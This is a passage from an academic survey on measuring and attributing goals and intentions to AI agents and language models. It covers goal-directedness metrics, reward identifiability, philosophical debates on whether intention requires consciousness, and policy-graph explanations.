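Kenton's and Ward's tests give yes-or-no answers, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how goal-directed a system is. It builds on Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does, and it calculates how much this helps.

They begin with a utility function U, a score for each possible outcome. An agent pursuing U might be brilliant or clumsy, so they consider every level of success that is possible. For each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, in order to assume as little else as possible. When there is a single decision, these policies have the form

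P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × expected U of action a in state s),

where β stands for competence. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. MacDermott and colleagues pick the β that best predicts the real policy and compare its predictions with random guessing. With n actions available, the score for one decision is the average of

log P(a | s) − log(1/n)

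over what the agent actually does. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

In a simple example, a mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

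They also measured goal-directedness in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which wind may push the agent towards a cliff. As they widened the target from one square to four, the best policy's goal-directedness score fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. When they allowed any utility function over positions, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and so looked like an agent with a narrower goal.

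The measure's main weakness is this sensitivity to the choice of outcomes. If U may depend on the agent's actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because its goal can be to do exactly what it does. Measuring a language model's goals with respect to the text it writes would therefore reveal very little. If U leaves out what the agent is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. The calculation also requires trying out policies in the environment, whereas the intention score is simpler and is computed from recordings.

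### Many goals, one policy

If the robot chooses the charger over a crate nine times in ten, its MEG for "have a full battery" is 0.37. Its MEG for "stand in the bay" is also 0.37, as long as the chargers always work. A better formula wouldn't distinguish the two goals, since the same behaviour fits both.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described this problem in 2000, in work on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward function from behaviour. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019), they characterised all the reward functions that would explain a given policy and pointed out that many are degenerate. The simplest is a reward of zero everywhere, an example that *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) also uses. Every policy is optimal under this reward, so it fits any robot's behaviour.

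In a less trivial case, the robot gets 5 extra points when it arrives at the charger and loses them when it leaves, or at the end of the shift if it is still there. The extra points always cancel, so the best policy stays the same, but anyone reading the new reward function would think the robot had a goal of being at the charger. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) covers this kind of change, called potential shaping, and identifies which other changes to the reward leave the best policies unchanged.

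For the randomised policies that MacDermott and colleagues use, there is an exact formula for the compatible rewards. Leaving out its time index, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it as

r(s, a) = log P(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state),

where γ is how much the agent discounts later rewards, and v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. If there are 1,000 states, 1,000 numbers are therefore free. More recordings can't pin them down. In the numerical example in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), the policy and the workings of the environment were fully known, and the fitted reward reproduced the policy closely but still wasn't the true reward.

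One way to resolve this ambiguity is to vary the environment. With the bay's power off, a robot that wants a full battery should behave differently from one that wants to stand in the bay. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observing optimal behaviour under all possible dynamics determines the reward, except for adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number, neither of which changes what is best (reported in Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*). But nobody can run a warehouse under all possible dynamics, and a few variations may not be enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition under which rewards inferred from two environments will lead to optimal behaviour in a third. If the condition fails, some of those rewards will lead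 to worse behaviour there.

The other common reply is to restrict the hypotheses. Researchers may prefer the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from its rivals, or one that is zero in most places. These rules select a reward, but the recordings don't show that it is the right one.

### Bad planning or strange goals

Armstrong and Mindermann's own objection survives any amount of variation. The methods so far assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or at least that its mistakes are random. Drop that assumption, and behaviour becomes the joint product of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into a policy. Anyone who sees only the policy has one known and two unknowns. The robot's trips to the charger fit all of these descriptions:

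- It wants a charged battery and plans well.
- It wants to be stranded and plans perversely, always choosing what serves its goal worst.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces these trips whatever the reward.
- It wants, in each state, to do exactly what it does there, and looks no further ahead.

Switching off the power can't distinguish a good planner from a perverse planner with the opposite reward, because the two behave identically in every environment.

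Choosing the simplest description would not reliably pick out the first one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any planner and reward that fit the policy can be used to generate it, so the program for the pair must be at least about as long as the shortest program for the policy. The third and fourth descriptions need hardly more than that, because a few lines of code can build them from the policy, so they are among the simplest available. The second is longer than the first by only a couple of minus signs. Parts of the argument are only semi-formal, because it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language, which nobody has settled.

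They conclude that observers need assumptions about what agents want or what mistakes they make, and cannot get these assumptions from observation alone. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

All three formal tests make an assumption like this. Kenton and colleagues require optimal responses, and Ward and colleagues require them for their equivalence proof. MEG allows for random mistakes but gives the same score to a goal and its opposite. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting to reach it, and also 0.69 for wanting to avoid it and failing every time. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a sign to the score would distinguish success from failure, but this assumes that agents don't systematically act against their own goals.

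That assumption seems reasonable for the robot. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about humans, whose planning nobody designed, whereas engineers know that training selected the robot's policy for earning reward. That selection is good evidence against a perverse planner but weaker evidence about the goal, because an agent can learn to pursue something that coincided with reward only during training.

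### Measurements on language models

A language model that fails at a task may be incapable of it or may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score at full use of its abilities − random score).

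A goal-directedness (GD) of 1 means that the model did as well as it could, even if that wasn't very well. In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Each measurement of a block was off by about 10 per cent, but the models could measure as often as they liked. In a separate test, the models only had to estimate one block's height, and their errors were used in 10,000 simulated runs of the full task. If the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high, a tower of two random blocks averages 16 centimetres. If the simulated runs average 17.5 for a model that measures as well as it can, and the model's actual towers average 16.9, it gained 0.9 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 1.5, so its GD is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6.

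They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each combination of task and number of blocks 30 times. Most models scored below 1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked similarly across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model.

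These models are now old, but the method still applies. So does its main limitation, which is that it measures only effort towards the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing those goals rather than slacking.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether a model would pursue things that its instructions gave it no reason to pursue. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, move through grids to a target square. Rotating or mirroring the grids made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless,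 the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time expected from a model with no preference. Its success rate was 71.4 per cent with the key present and 75.5 per cent without it, but with only about a hundred pairs of runs, this difference could easily be due to chance.

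The useless key is a rough version of the guaranteed-outcome test. With no door, the model can get through without the key, so it should ignore the key if it seeks it only as a means of getting through. It mostly did, and the remaining 17 per cent of cases could reflect a learned attraction to keys or confusion. The counts don't distinguish these.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that researchers have to look inside the network as well as at its behaviour. They could decode a coarse map of the grid from the network, and this map was broadly consistent with the model's moves. They cite two recent criticisms of purely behavioural methods. Bellot and colleagues (2025) proved that differences between an agent's model of the world and the actual world limit what anyone can infer about its goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that the methods fail when goals are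 coarse or underspecified, or when several agents interact.

Bellot's result and GPT-4's translation of the C-4 instructions both make it important to know what an agent believes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) tests whether belief is a useful notion for language models. Smolin infers a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interprets it as a degree of belief, and checks whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. He finds that it does for highly capable models, and that the predictions generally improve with capability.

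## Whether an intention requires conscious experience

To apply Ward and colleagues' test to the warehouse robot, we have to find out whether it would still drive to the charger if it were guaranteed a full battery, but not whether it feels anything. But many people think that a thing that feels nothing can't intend anything. If they are right, a robot could pass every test in the last section and still not intend to recharge.

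They reject the claim that "the agent intends X" can be true, or at least warranted, when "there is something it is like to be the agent" is false or undecided. The stronger version of this claim is that an agent could have intentions without any experience. The weaker version is that we can be justified in attributing an intention before we know whether the agent has experience. Explaining a robot's trip requires only the weaker version, and some arguments offered for the stronger version support only the weaker one.

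### Experience and access

The phrase "something it is like" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat. In "On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness" (1995), Ned Block calls this subjective experience phenomenal consciousness and distinguishes it from access consciousness. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for controlling action and speech. In one of his examples, you are deep in conversation and notice at noon that a pneumatic drill has been making a deafening noise outside. On Block's account, you experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon.

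For the reverse case, Block starts from blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their field of vision, yet when prompted, they guess well what is there. Block imagines a patient who learns to prompt himself. This patient finds himself knowing there is an X on his left and can reason and act on that knowledge, but he has no conscious experience of seeing it. Block claims only that this description makes sense, not that such patients exist.

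The robot has access in a modest sense, because its charge reading affects both its route and the status message it prints. An engineer can trace both effects. A goal that affected nothing couldn't guide the robot, so an intention plausibly requires some access. The dispute is about whether it also requires conscious experience.

An intention doesn't require conscious experience at every moment. Someone who has decided to fly to Rome on Friday still intends to go while in dreamless sleep on Thursday night. But the sleeper will wake up and think about the flight again, so this example doesn't show that something that never has experiences could have intentions.

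### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy was the most permissive writer on this subject. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he holds that ascribing a belief or an intention to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine.

McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat and that he insists on them partly as a provocation. Ascribing beliefs was more useful when his own heating went wrong. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that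 the water was cold. Neither did, and the cause was a stuck valve, but looking for false beliefs had given him a short list of places to check without any knowledge of the wiring.

McCarthy gives several reasons for ascribing beliefs even to a program whose complete code we have. For instance, simulating the program might be a billion times too slow, and a statement about its beliefs can cover more situations than any finite number of simulations. By his own account, these reasons are all about the limits of our knowledge. They therefore support the view that ascribing beliefs is useful whether or not the program feels anything.

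Legitimacy is harder to establish. McCarthy ascribes mental qualities one at a time instead of bundling them into a "mind", and he declines to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". Somebody who thinks X is experience will feel that he has changed the subject. If "she intends to catch the train" conveys, among other things, that she can feel, then the same words convey less about a machine, and the ascription fails McCarthy's own test for legitimacy.

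McCarthy also explains why an intention might be impossible to find in a machine's detailed physical state. He calls an output deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. This assumes a model in which we can change the intentions and keep everything else fixed, but the physical world may not allow that separation. He gives the example of two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. They can settle the disagreement by watching a film because they share a rough theory of skiing, although neither could describe the exact physical world in which the pupil had bent his knees. On this view, a concept such as deliberate action has a definite meaning within an approximate theory, but may seem to disappear when someone examines the machine in too much detail.

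### Dennett's patterns

In "Intentional Systems" (1971), Daniel Dennett wrote that one can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will make a sensible move. The last method, the intentional stance, is usually the only practical one against a good program. Dennett said at the time that he wasn't claiming that such systems really have beliefs. By *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he held that being reliably and richly predictable in this way is all there is to having them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the stance as a pragmatic strategy without metaphysical implications, which fits Dennett's earlier view better than his later one.

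Attributing an intention to something has to improve on what we could predict without it. Otherwise, everything might qualify as having intentions. Dennett considers a lectern that supposedly believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This predicts that the lectern won't move, which we already knew.

"Real Patterns" (1991) makes this more exact. Dennett argues that a pattern in data is real if one can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. In the earlier log, the robot made 1,000 decisions either to charge or to take the next job. Listing them takes one bit per decision, or 1,000 bits. Someone who has the charge readings can instead record the rule "it charges when the battery is low" and the positions of the 20 exceptions. Each position takes about 10 bits, so the exceptions take about 200 bits, plus a little for the rule.

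The false rule, "it charges when it is near the charger", shortens the log by just as much. Both patterns are real in that log, and only the 40 edited states give evidence for one over the other. Dennett accepts that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there may be no further fact about which of them has found the real beliefs.

One objection from explainability research is that the stance assumes rationality. In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, Páez points out that Dennett leaves "rational" vague, that we often explain people's behaviour by irrational desires, and that deep learning systems inherit biases from their training. The objection has some force, because MacDermott and colleagues' measure allows for agents' mistakes only if they are random.

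Dennett also thought that philosophers should first explain how a system can have beliefs and goals and then explain consciousness in terms of them, whereas his critics reverse this order.

### Desires as functional states

According to functionalism, a state is a desire because of what causes it and what it causes. A robot's desire to recharge, for example, is a state that low charge tends to cause and that, together with information about where the chargers are, tends to send the robot to one of them. Any state that plays this role is the desire, whatever it is made of. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, who says that on the standard theory a state can be a desire without being part of consciousness.

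*AI Wellbeing* adds two arguments. The first is that we can conceive of an agent who acts purely out of duty and takes no pleasure in it. This separates desire from pleasure, but acting out of duty might still feel like something. The second is that if an advanced alien species made contact, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether their brains could produce experience. This is good support for the weaker claim, but it doesn't establish the stronger one, that beliefs and desires can exist without experience. Similarly, people can know that a glass contains water without knowing that it contains H₂O, but it doesn't follow that there could be water without H₂O.

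Functionalism also gives researchers something to look for inside a network. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a method of listing the typical causes and effects of a belief, a desire and an intention, then checking whether an internal state fits exactly one of the lists. It argues that current tools for inspecting networks can't apply this test in some central cases. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein similarly divide the question into whether language models have the right internal representations and whether they have the right dispositions to act.

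### What companies intend

Companies and courts have intentions, but few people think that a company has conscious experiences. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that talk of a group's intentions is more than a manner of speaking, because a group's attitudes can differ from those of most of its members.

| | Are the old batteries worn out? | Can we afford new ones? | Should we buy them? |
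|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's rules require its decision to follow from its answers to the first two questions, it will buy the batteries even though two of its three directors oppose it. To predict what the company does next, one has to know what the company intends.

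List later argued, tentatively, that groups lack phenomenal consciousness ("What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?", 2018), though Eric Schwitzgebel had argued in 2015 that materialists should think the United States is probably conscious. The larger problem with the analogy is that conscious directors carry out every step of the company's reasoning. The case suggests that whatever has the intention need not itself be conscious, but it doesn't show that intentions could exist without any conscious being involved.

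### Fiction, pattern or state

People who agree that "the robot intends to recharge" is a good thing to say may mean very different things by it.

| Reading | What the sentence means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful fiction | It helps to pretend that the robot has this aim | Pretending stops helping |
| Real pattern | Attributing the aim predicts the robot's behaviour better, or more briefly, than the alternatives | The predictions fail in new situations |
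| Functional state | Something inside the robot plays the part of an intention | An intervention finds that nothing does |

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) takes the first approach, treating talk with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. The other two approaches would differ on a robot that looked up its actions in a table with an entry for every possible history. Such a robot could show the pattern perfectly without having any state that does what an intention does.

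None of these readings of intention refers to conscious experience, but they differ in what they require of a faithful attribution. A researcher who treats intentions as fictions can't also offer them as true of the policy, because a fiction can be useful and false, as Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted words were. The pattern reading requires an attribution to be behaviourally faithful, and the functional reading requires it to be mechanistically faithful.

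### Searle's objection

John Searle thought all this was a mistake. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes him recalling that he asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and that McCarthy said it had three.

In "Consciousness, Explanatory Inversion, and Cognitive Science" (1990) and *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle contrasts a thirsty person, who really has a desire, with a "thirsty" lawn, which we only describe as if it had one. If as-if desires counted as real, he says, water would want to reach the bottom of the hill and everything would have a mind. Searle thinks thermostats and computers are like the lawn, except for any meanings their users give to their signals.

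To say which states are real, he proposes the connection principle, according to which a state is genuinely about something only if it could, at least in principle, become conscious. The argument runs as follows:

1. A desire presents its object under a particular aspect. A man can want water without wanting H₂O if he doesn't know that they are the same.
2. No facts about behaviour or neurons, described from the outside, determine that aspect.
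3. While a desire is unconscious, nothing is going on except the activity of neurons.
4. So an unconscious desire can have an aspect only because it is able to cause a conscious thought that has one.

It follows that a robot incapable of consciousness has no desires, and no intentions either.

Attributing aims to robots doesn't commit us to attributing them to everything. Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes lawns and flowing water because neither adapts its behaviour when the consequences of that behaviour change. A lawn will not find another route to the tap if someone moves the sprinkler. Water flows round a stone, but it would still run downhill if doing so had entirely different consequences.

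The weak step in the connection principle is the second. When a robot has new batteries, its charge runs low just as its clock reaches four hours. An engineer can tell which of the two the robot responds to by fitting a worn battery. Water and H₂O also coincide, but a man who wants water and has never heard of H₂O will ignore a bottle labelled "H₂O". Searle would say that such tests always leave some alternatives open. In "Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person" (1987), he argued that each of us knows perfectly well what he means, so any theory on which behaviour leaves this undecided must be wrong. But this shows at most that something besides behaviour settles what we mean. It might be the way our brains are organised, which a robot could share.

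The words "in principle" are also a problem. Searle would count an unconscious desire as a desire even if brain damage prevented it from ever becoming conscious. In that case, there is only a structure that would cause a conscious thought if the damage weren't there. It is hard to see why a thought that will never occur should determine what the structure is about now.

### Experience as the source of aboutness

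Terence Horgan and John Tienson went further than Searle in "The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality" (2002), arguing that experience is about things in its own right. On their view, a brain in a vat whose experiences exactly matched yours would share a basic kind of content with you, even if it had never been in contact with the world. They also argue that thinking has a feel. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can mean that relatives who visit can be boring or that going to see relatives can be boring, and hearing it one way feels different from hearing it the other way.

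In *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011), Uriah Kriegel argues that unconscious states are about whatever an ideal interpreter would take them to be about. Since interpreting is itself a conscious activity, all aboutness on this view ultimately derives from experience. The view still seems to allow an unconscious robot to have a derived intention to recharge, provided that a good enough interpreter would attribute one to it.

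The best argument for this family of views is that a state's causes and effects don't settle what it is about, but experience does. The claim about experience is doubtful. Saul Kripke, writing about Wittgenstein in 1982, imagined someone whose past additions all fit both ordinary addition and a strange rule that gives 5 for some numbers he has never added. Nothing about how adding feels settles which rule he was following. If feelings don't settle what a person means by "plus", they may not settle what a person intends.

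A more practical argument is that experience might help agents keep to their intentions. Perhaps people keep to their plans partly because abandoning them feels bad, and nothing without feelings could keep to its plans as reliably. That would be an empirical discovery, and the formal tests could detect the difference in behaviour.

Some objections to machine intentions don't concern experience. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that language models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words meaning. One could accept this and still hold that a robot intends to recharge, because it can drive to a charger without meaning anything by it.

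Someone who can't decide between the two sides can still estimate how much the decision matters. Let q be the probability that intention requires experience, and e the probability that a particular agent has experience. Suppose that the agent has passed every other test, and treat the two questions as independent. Then

P(the agent has the intention) = (1 − q) + q × e.

With q at 0.3 and e at 0.01, the result is 0.703. With q at 0.9, it is 0.109. When e is this small, the result depends almost entirely on q, so research that raised e from 0.01 to 0.02 would hardly change anybody's willingness to attribute the intention. Somebody who is certain that intention requires experience can't be more confident that the agent has the intention than that it has experience.

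### Chalmers's thought log

David Chalmers proposes a way to proceed without settling whether an intention requires conscious experience. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he describes as a rough draft, he calls on researchers to build systems that record an AI system's propositional attitudes over time. These are states such as believing that something is the case, or wanting or intending it to be. In his example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A fuller log would also show which earlier entries were the reasons for later ones.

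A list of active concepts isn't enough, he argues. A network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent killing humans or not killing them. Even a complete proposition isn't enough, since believing that a war has started is different from wanting one to start.

Chalmers expects people to object that AI systems have no beliefs or desires because they lack consciousness or minds. He responds by defining generalised attitudes that require neither. For example, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, and few people would say that this takes a mind. Researchers can log such states without settling the philosophical questions. He distinguishes this from a second project, which uses the same methods to find out whether AI systems have genuine beliefs and desires. He suspects that the dispute over that question is partly verbal, because there may be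 several notions close to belief and people disagree about which of them to call "belief".

There may be two notions of intention, one that requires conscious experience and one that doesn't. The second includes everything that helps predict where a robot will go, so it seems to be the one we need to explain the robot's behavior. The first might matter more if we were asking whether someone had wronged the robot by switching it off.

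Chalmers says conscious states would be harder to log, because we could know everything about a system's computations and still not know what it experiences, if anything. That gap may not exist for attitudes that researchers define by their function. But nobody can yet produce a thought log, and the methods he reviews are better at finding concepts and belief-like states than the goals that an explanation by purpose describes.

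Chalmers has since applied a similar idea to conversation. In the abstract of a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. According to the paper of the same name, as quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a system has a quasi-belief if one can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief. Interpretivists, such as the later Dennett, say that this is what belief is, whereas Chalmers only stipulates a new word. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) stresses that the word is neutral about whether a quasi-belief is a genuine belief.

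Chalmers says that quasi-beliefs are easy to have and that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. Congdon thinks they are too easy to have, since ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could have a quasi-desire to know more about its user. He also objects that a single instruction to play a villain reverses a modern language model's quasi-beliefs. He prefers to say that such models predict and steer. The villain objection is an example of what *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls the robustness strategy, which argues against attributing minds to language models by showing that their humanlike behaviour breaks down easily.

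If an agent's goals are fragile, that is a good reason to attribute less to it, and fragility can be measured. If a goal disappears when somebody rephrases the prompt, the explanation should say that the agent has the goal under the original prompt. This doesn't show that the word "goal" is wrong. It also does little harm that intentions are easy to attribute, as long as each attribution predicts something that could turn out to be false.

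Language models raise a special difficulty about experience, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes well. When an animal behaves as if in pain, nobody supposes that it learned to do so by copying creatures in pain, but a language model did learn from such creatures' words. Imitation weakens the evidence for experience much more than the evidence for goals. An agent that imitates somebody in pain may feel nothing, whereas an agent that imitates somebody fetching a key ends up with the key, and will look for another route if its imitation is good enough. (This covers only aims that an agent pursues. One that writes "I want to help" has so far only written a sentence.)

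### Whether there is one correct log

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy conference, raises an old objection to thought logs. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson argued that even complete evidence about a person's behaviour, combined with the assumption that the person is rational, may fit several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires. If that is true of AI agents, there may be no unique sequence of attitudes to record, and the log's contents would depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand.

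The previous section gave reasons to take this seriously. The goals "have a full battery" and "stand in the bay" predict the same trips as long as the chargers work, and Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse planner fits the robot's behaviour in every environment. Chalmers concedes that theories that identify a state by how a system uses it often leave many indeterminacies. He recommends also considering what information the state carries, such as whether a unit in the network becomes active when the charge is low. That would help identify the robot's beliefs, but it would help less with its goals, because a goal describes something that isn't the case yet and so has less to correlate with.

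In 1979, McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. The solver can't prove that a solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. He expected the same of beliefs. This seems too optimistic for goals, partly because a robot's behavior can resemble a short message. A thousand trips in a warehouse where nothing ever changes provide little evidence about the robot's goal, and varying the environment provides more. McCarthy separately excludes the perverse planner by requiring that a machine do what it believes will achieve its goals. According to the conference abstract, this sort of constraint needs to be justified. For a trained robot, part of the justification is that training selected its policy for earning reward.

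McCarthy also suggested counting a belief as the machine's only if every reasonably good interpretation includes it. Applying this rule to goals would make the log shorter and more reliable. Before anyone cuts the power to the bay, the entry would be "goal: reach the bay", because both interpretations include that goal. Once the robot has turned away from a dead charger, the entry could be "goal: recharge". Interpreters would still disagree about what counts as reasonably good, but they could publish their standard with the log.

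The abstract's objection also depends on interpretivism, as its conclusion acknowledges. A functionalist can say that the network's wiring settles some questions that behaviour leaves open. The objection gives no special support to the view that intentions require experience, since Quine and Davidson were writing about people, who have experience.

### "As if" in explainability research

Researchers who build explanations have mostly given practical reasons for attributing intentions. In a 2024 preprint, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues consider agents whose policies are private or too complicated to read. They expect that inferring these agents' intentions will let people anticipate a whole sequence of actions, cooperate with machines more easily, and notice conflicts of values. For example, they say that if a driverless car doesn't slow down enough in a busy area, it matters that the car seems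 to put speed before safety. They don't claim that anyone can reliably infer intentions this way yet, and they say it is uncertain whether a solution is feasible.

The preprint's reasons are sound, but its starting point undermines them. It denies AI systems intentions on the grounds that they lack consciousness, and so assumes that intention requires consciousness, which is the point in dispute. Its definition of an intention, which follows Cohen and Levesque, doesn't mention experience. A robot might satisfy that definition or fail to, for instance by never committing to anything in Bratman's sense, and either result would be informative. But because the preprint rules out intentions at the start, it can only present the car's preference for speed as a helpful way of talking, when a regulator would want to know whether the preference is a fact about the policy.

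Freire and colleagues, more cautiously, accept as-if descriptions but ask for separate evidence before anyone attributes intentionality in a stronger sense. They don't find that evidence for current language models. Their requirement is reasonable if the stronger sense includes understanding or free will. It is less clear what more evidence we would need for a claim about the robot's aim once the claim had passed the guaranteed-outcome test and the robot's internal states had turned out to play the right part.

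### A wording that leaves experience open

An explanation can claim the intention without taking a side on experience. For the robot, assuming that the tests had come out this way, it might read:

In the situations we tested, the robot goes to the bay because going there leads to a charged battery. It turns away if the power is off, and carries on working if somebody has already swapped its battery. In this sense it intends to recharge. We cannot tell from these tests whether it experiences anything.

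The first two sentences are refutable claims about the policy. "In this sense" specifies which notion of intention the explanation uses, so a reader who agrees with Searle can reject the word and keep the information. The explanation does not use "as if" because Searle and others use that phrase to mean that there is no real intention.

The last sentence doesn't imply that the robot lacks experience either. According to Freire and colleagues, only 3.39 per cent of the philosophers in a 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems are conscious, and 82.42 per cent rejected or leaned against it. In a more recent survey, the median AI researcher estimated a 1 per cent chance that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, rising to 25 per cent for 2034 and 70 per cent for 2100. An explanation that began "although it feels nothing" would depend on those estimates,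 and the engineer who tested the robot's trips would have no evidence for that claim.

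## Explanations fitted to recorded behaviour

With enough recordings of a robot's trips, one can count how often each action follows each situation and where it leads, and use these counts to explain the trips. The Barcelona group has extended this approach to explanations by purpose, and measures how much of the behaviour they cover and how often the attributed purposes are expected to be fulfilled.

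### From recordings to a graph

A policy graph represents an agent's behaviour as simplified states connected by arrows. Each arrow is an action that led from one state to another, labelled with how often this happened. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) introduced the method that later work builds on. The system lets robots describe their policies and answer questions from the people who work with them. Hayes and Shah applied it to controllers ranging from hand-written rules to deep networks.

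The first step after recording is to choose a discretiser, a set of simple descriptions that replaces the raw state. A warehouse log might give the robot's position to the centimetre and its charge to a tenth of a per cent, so hardly any state would occur twice and frequencies could not be estimated. A discretiser could reduce this to whether the battery is low, whether the robot is in an aisle, in the corridor or at the charger, and whether it is carrying a crate. That leaves 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 states. If the robot was in one of these states 500 times and drove towards the charger 450 of those times, P(a | s) for that action is 0.9. Counting which states followed when the robot took that action gives P(s′ | s, a), and the share of all recorded moments spent in the state gives P(s).

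*Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) gives an example from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup. One cook is holding a dish and facing the onions. In 20 per cent of the recorded cases it reaches for an onion, which does nothing because its hands are full, and in 80 per cent it moves right.

If a discretiser has too few descriptions, it lumps together situations that the agent treats differently. If it has too many, most states occur once or never, so the counts are unreliable. A decision tree can generate the descriptions automatically by finding splits that separate the agent's actions, but Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that people may not understand the resulting thresholds.

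Hayes and Shah's method answers questions such as what the agent will do in a given state, when it performs a given action, and why it didn't perform some other action. To answer the last, a program finds similar states in which the agent usually did perform the action and reports how they differ from the state in question. For example, it might report that the robot didn't go to the charger because its battery wasn't low. These are all answers to "how come?", and because they come from correlations, they can't rule out rival explanations such as the near-charger rule.

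### Running the graph as a policy

Hayes and Shah checked their system's sentences against sentences written by experts. This tests whether the explanations are plausible, not faithful. In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method*, Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao added a test that needs no experts. They turned the graph into a surrogate policy, which looks up the current simplified state and takes the action the agent most often took there. They then ran the surrogate and the agent on the same task.

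The task was Cartpole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. They began with ten descriptions, such as "pole falling left" and "cart near the middle", and the surrogate kept dropping the pole. The agent had learned that a moving cart can hold a tilted pole steady, and none of the ten descriptions covered this. After they added "stuck left" and "stuck right", the surrogate worked. (As printed, the new descriptions apply only when the pole's angular velocity is exactly zero, which almost never happens, so the program presumably allowed some tolerance.)

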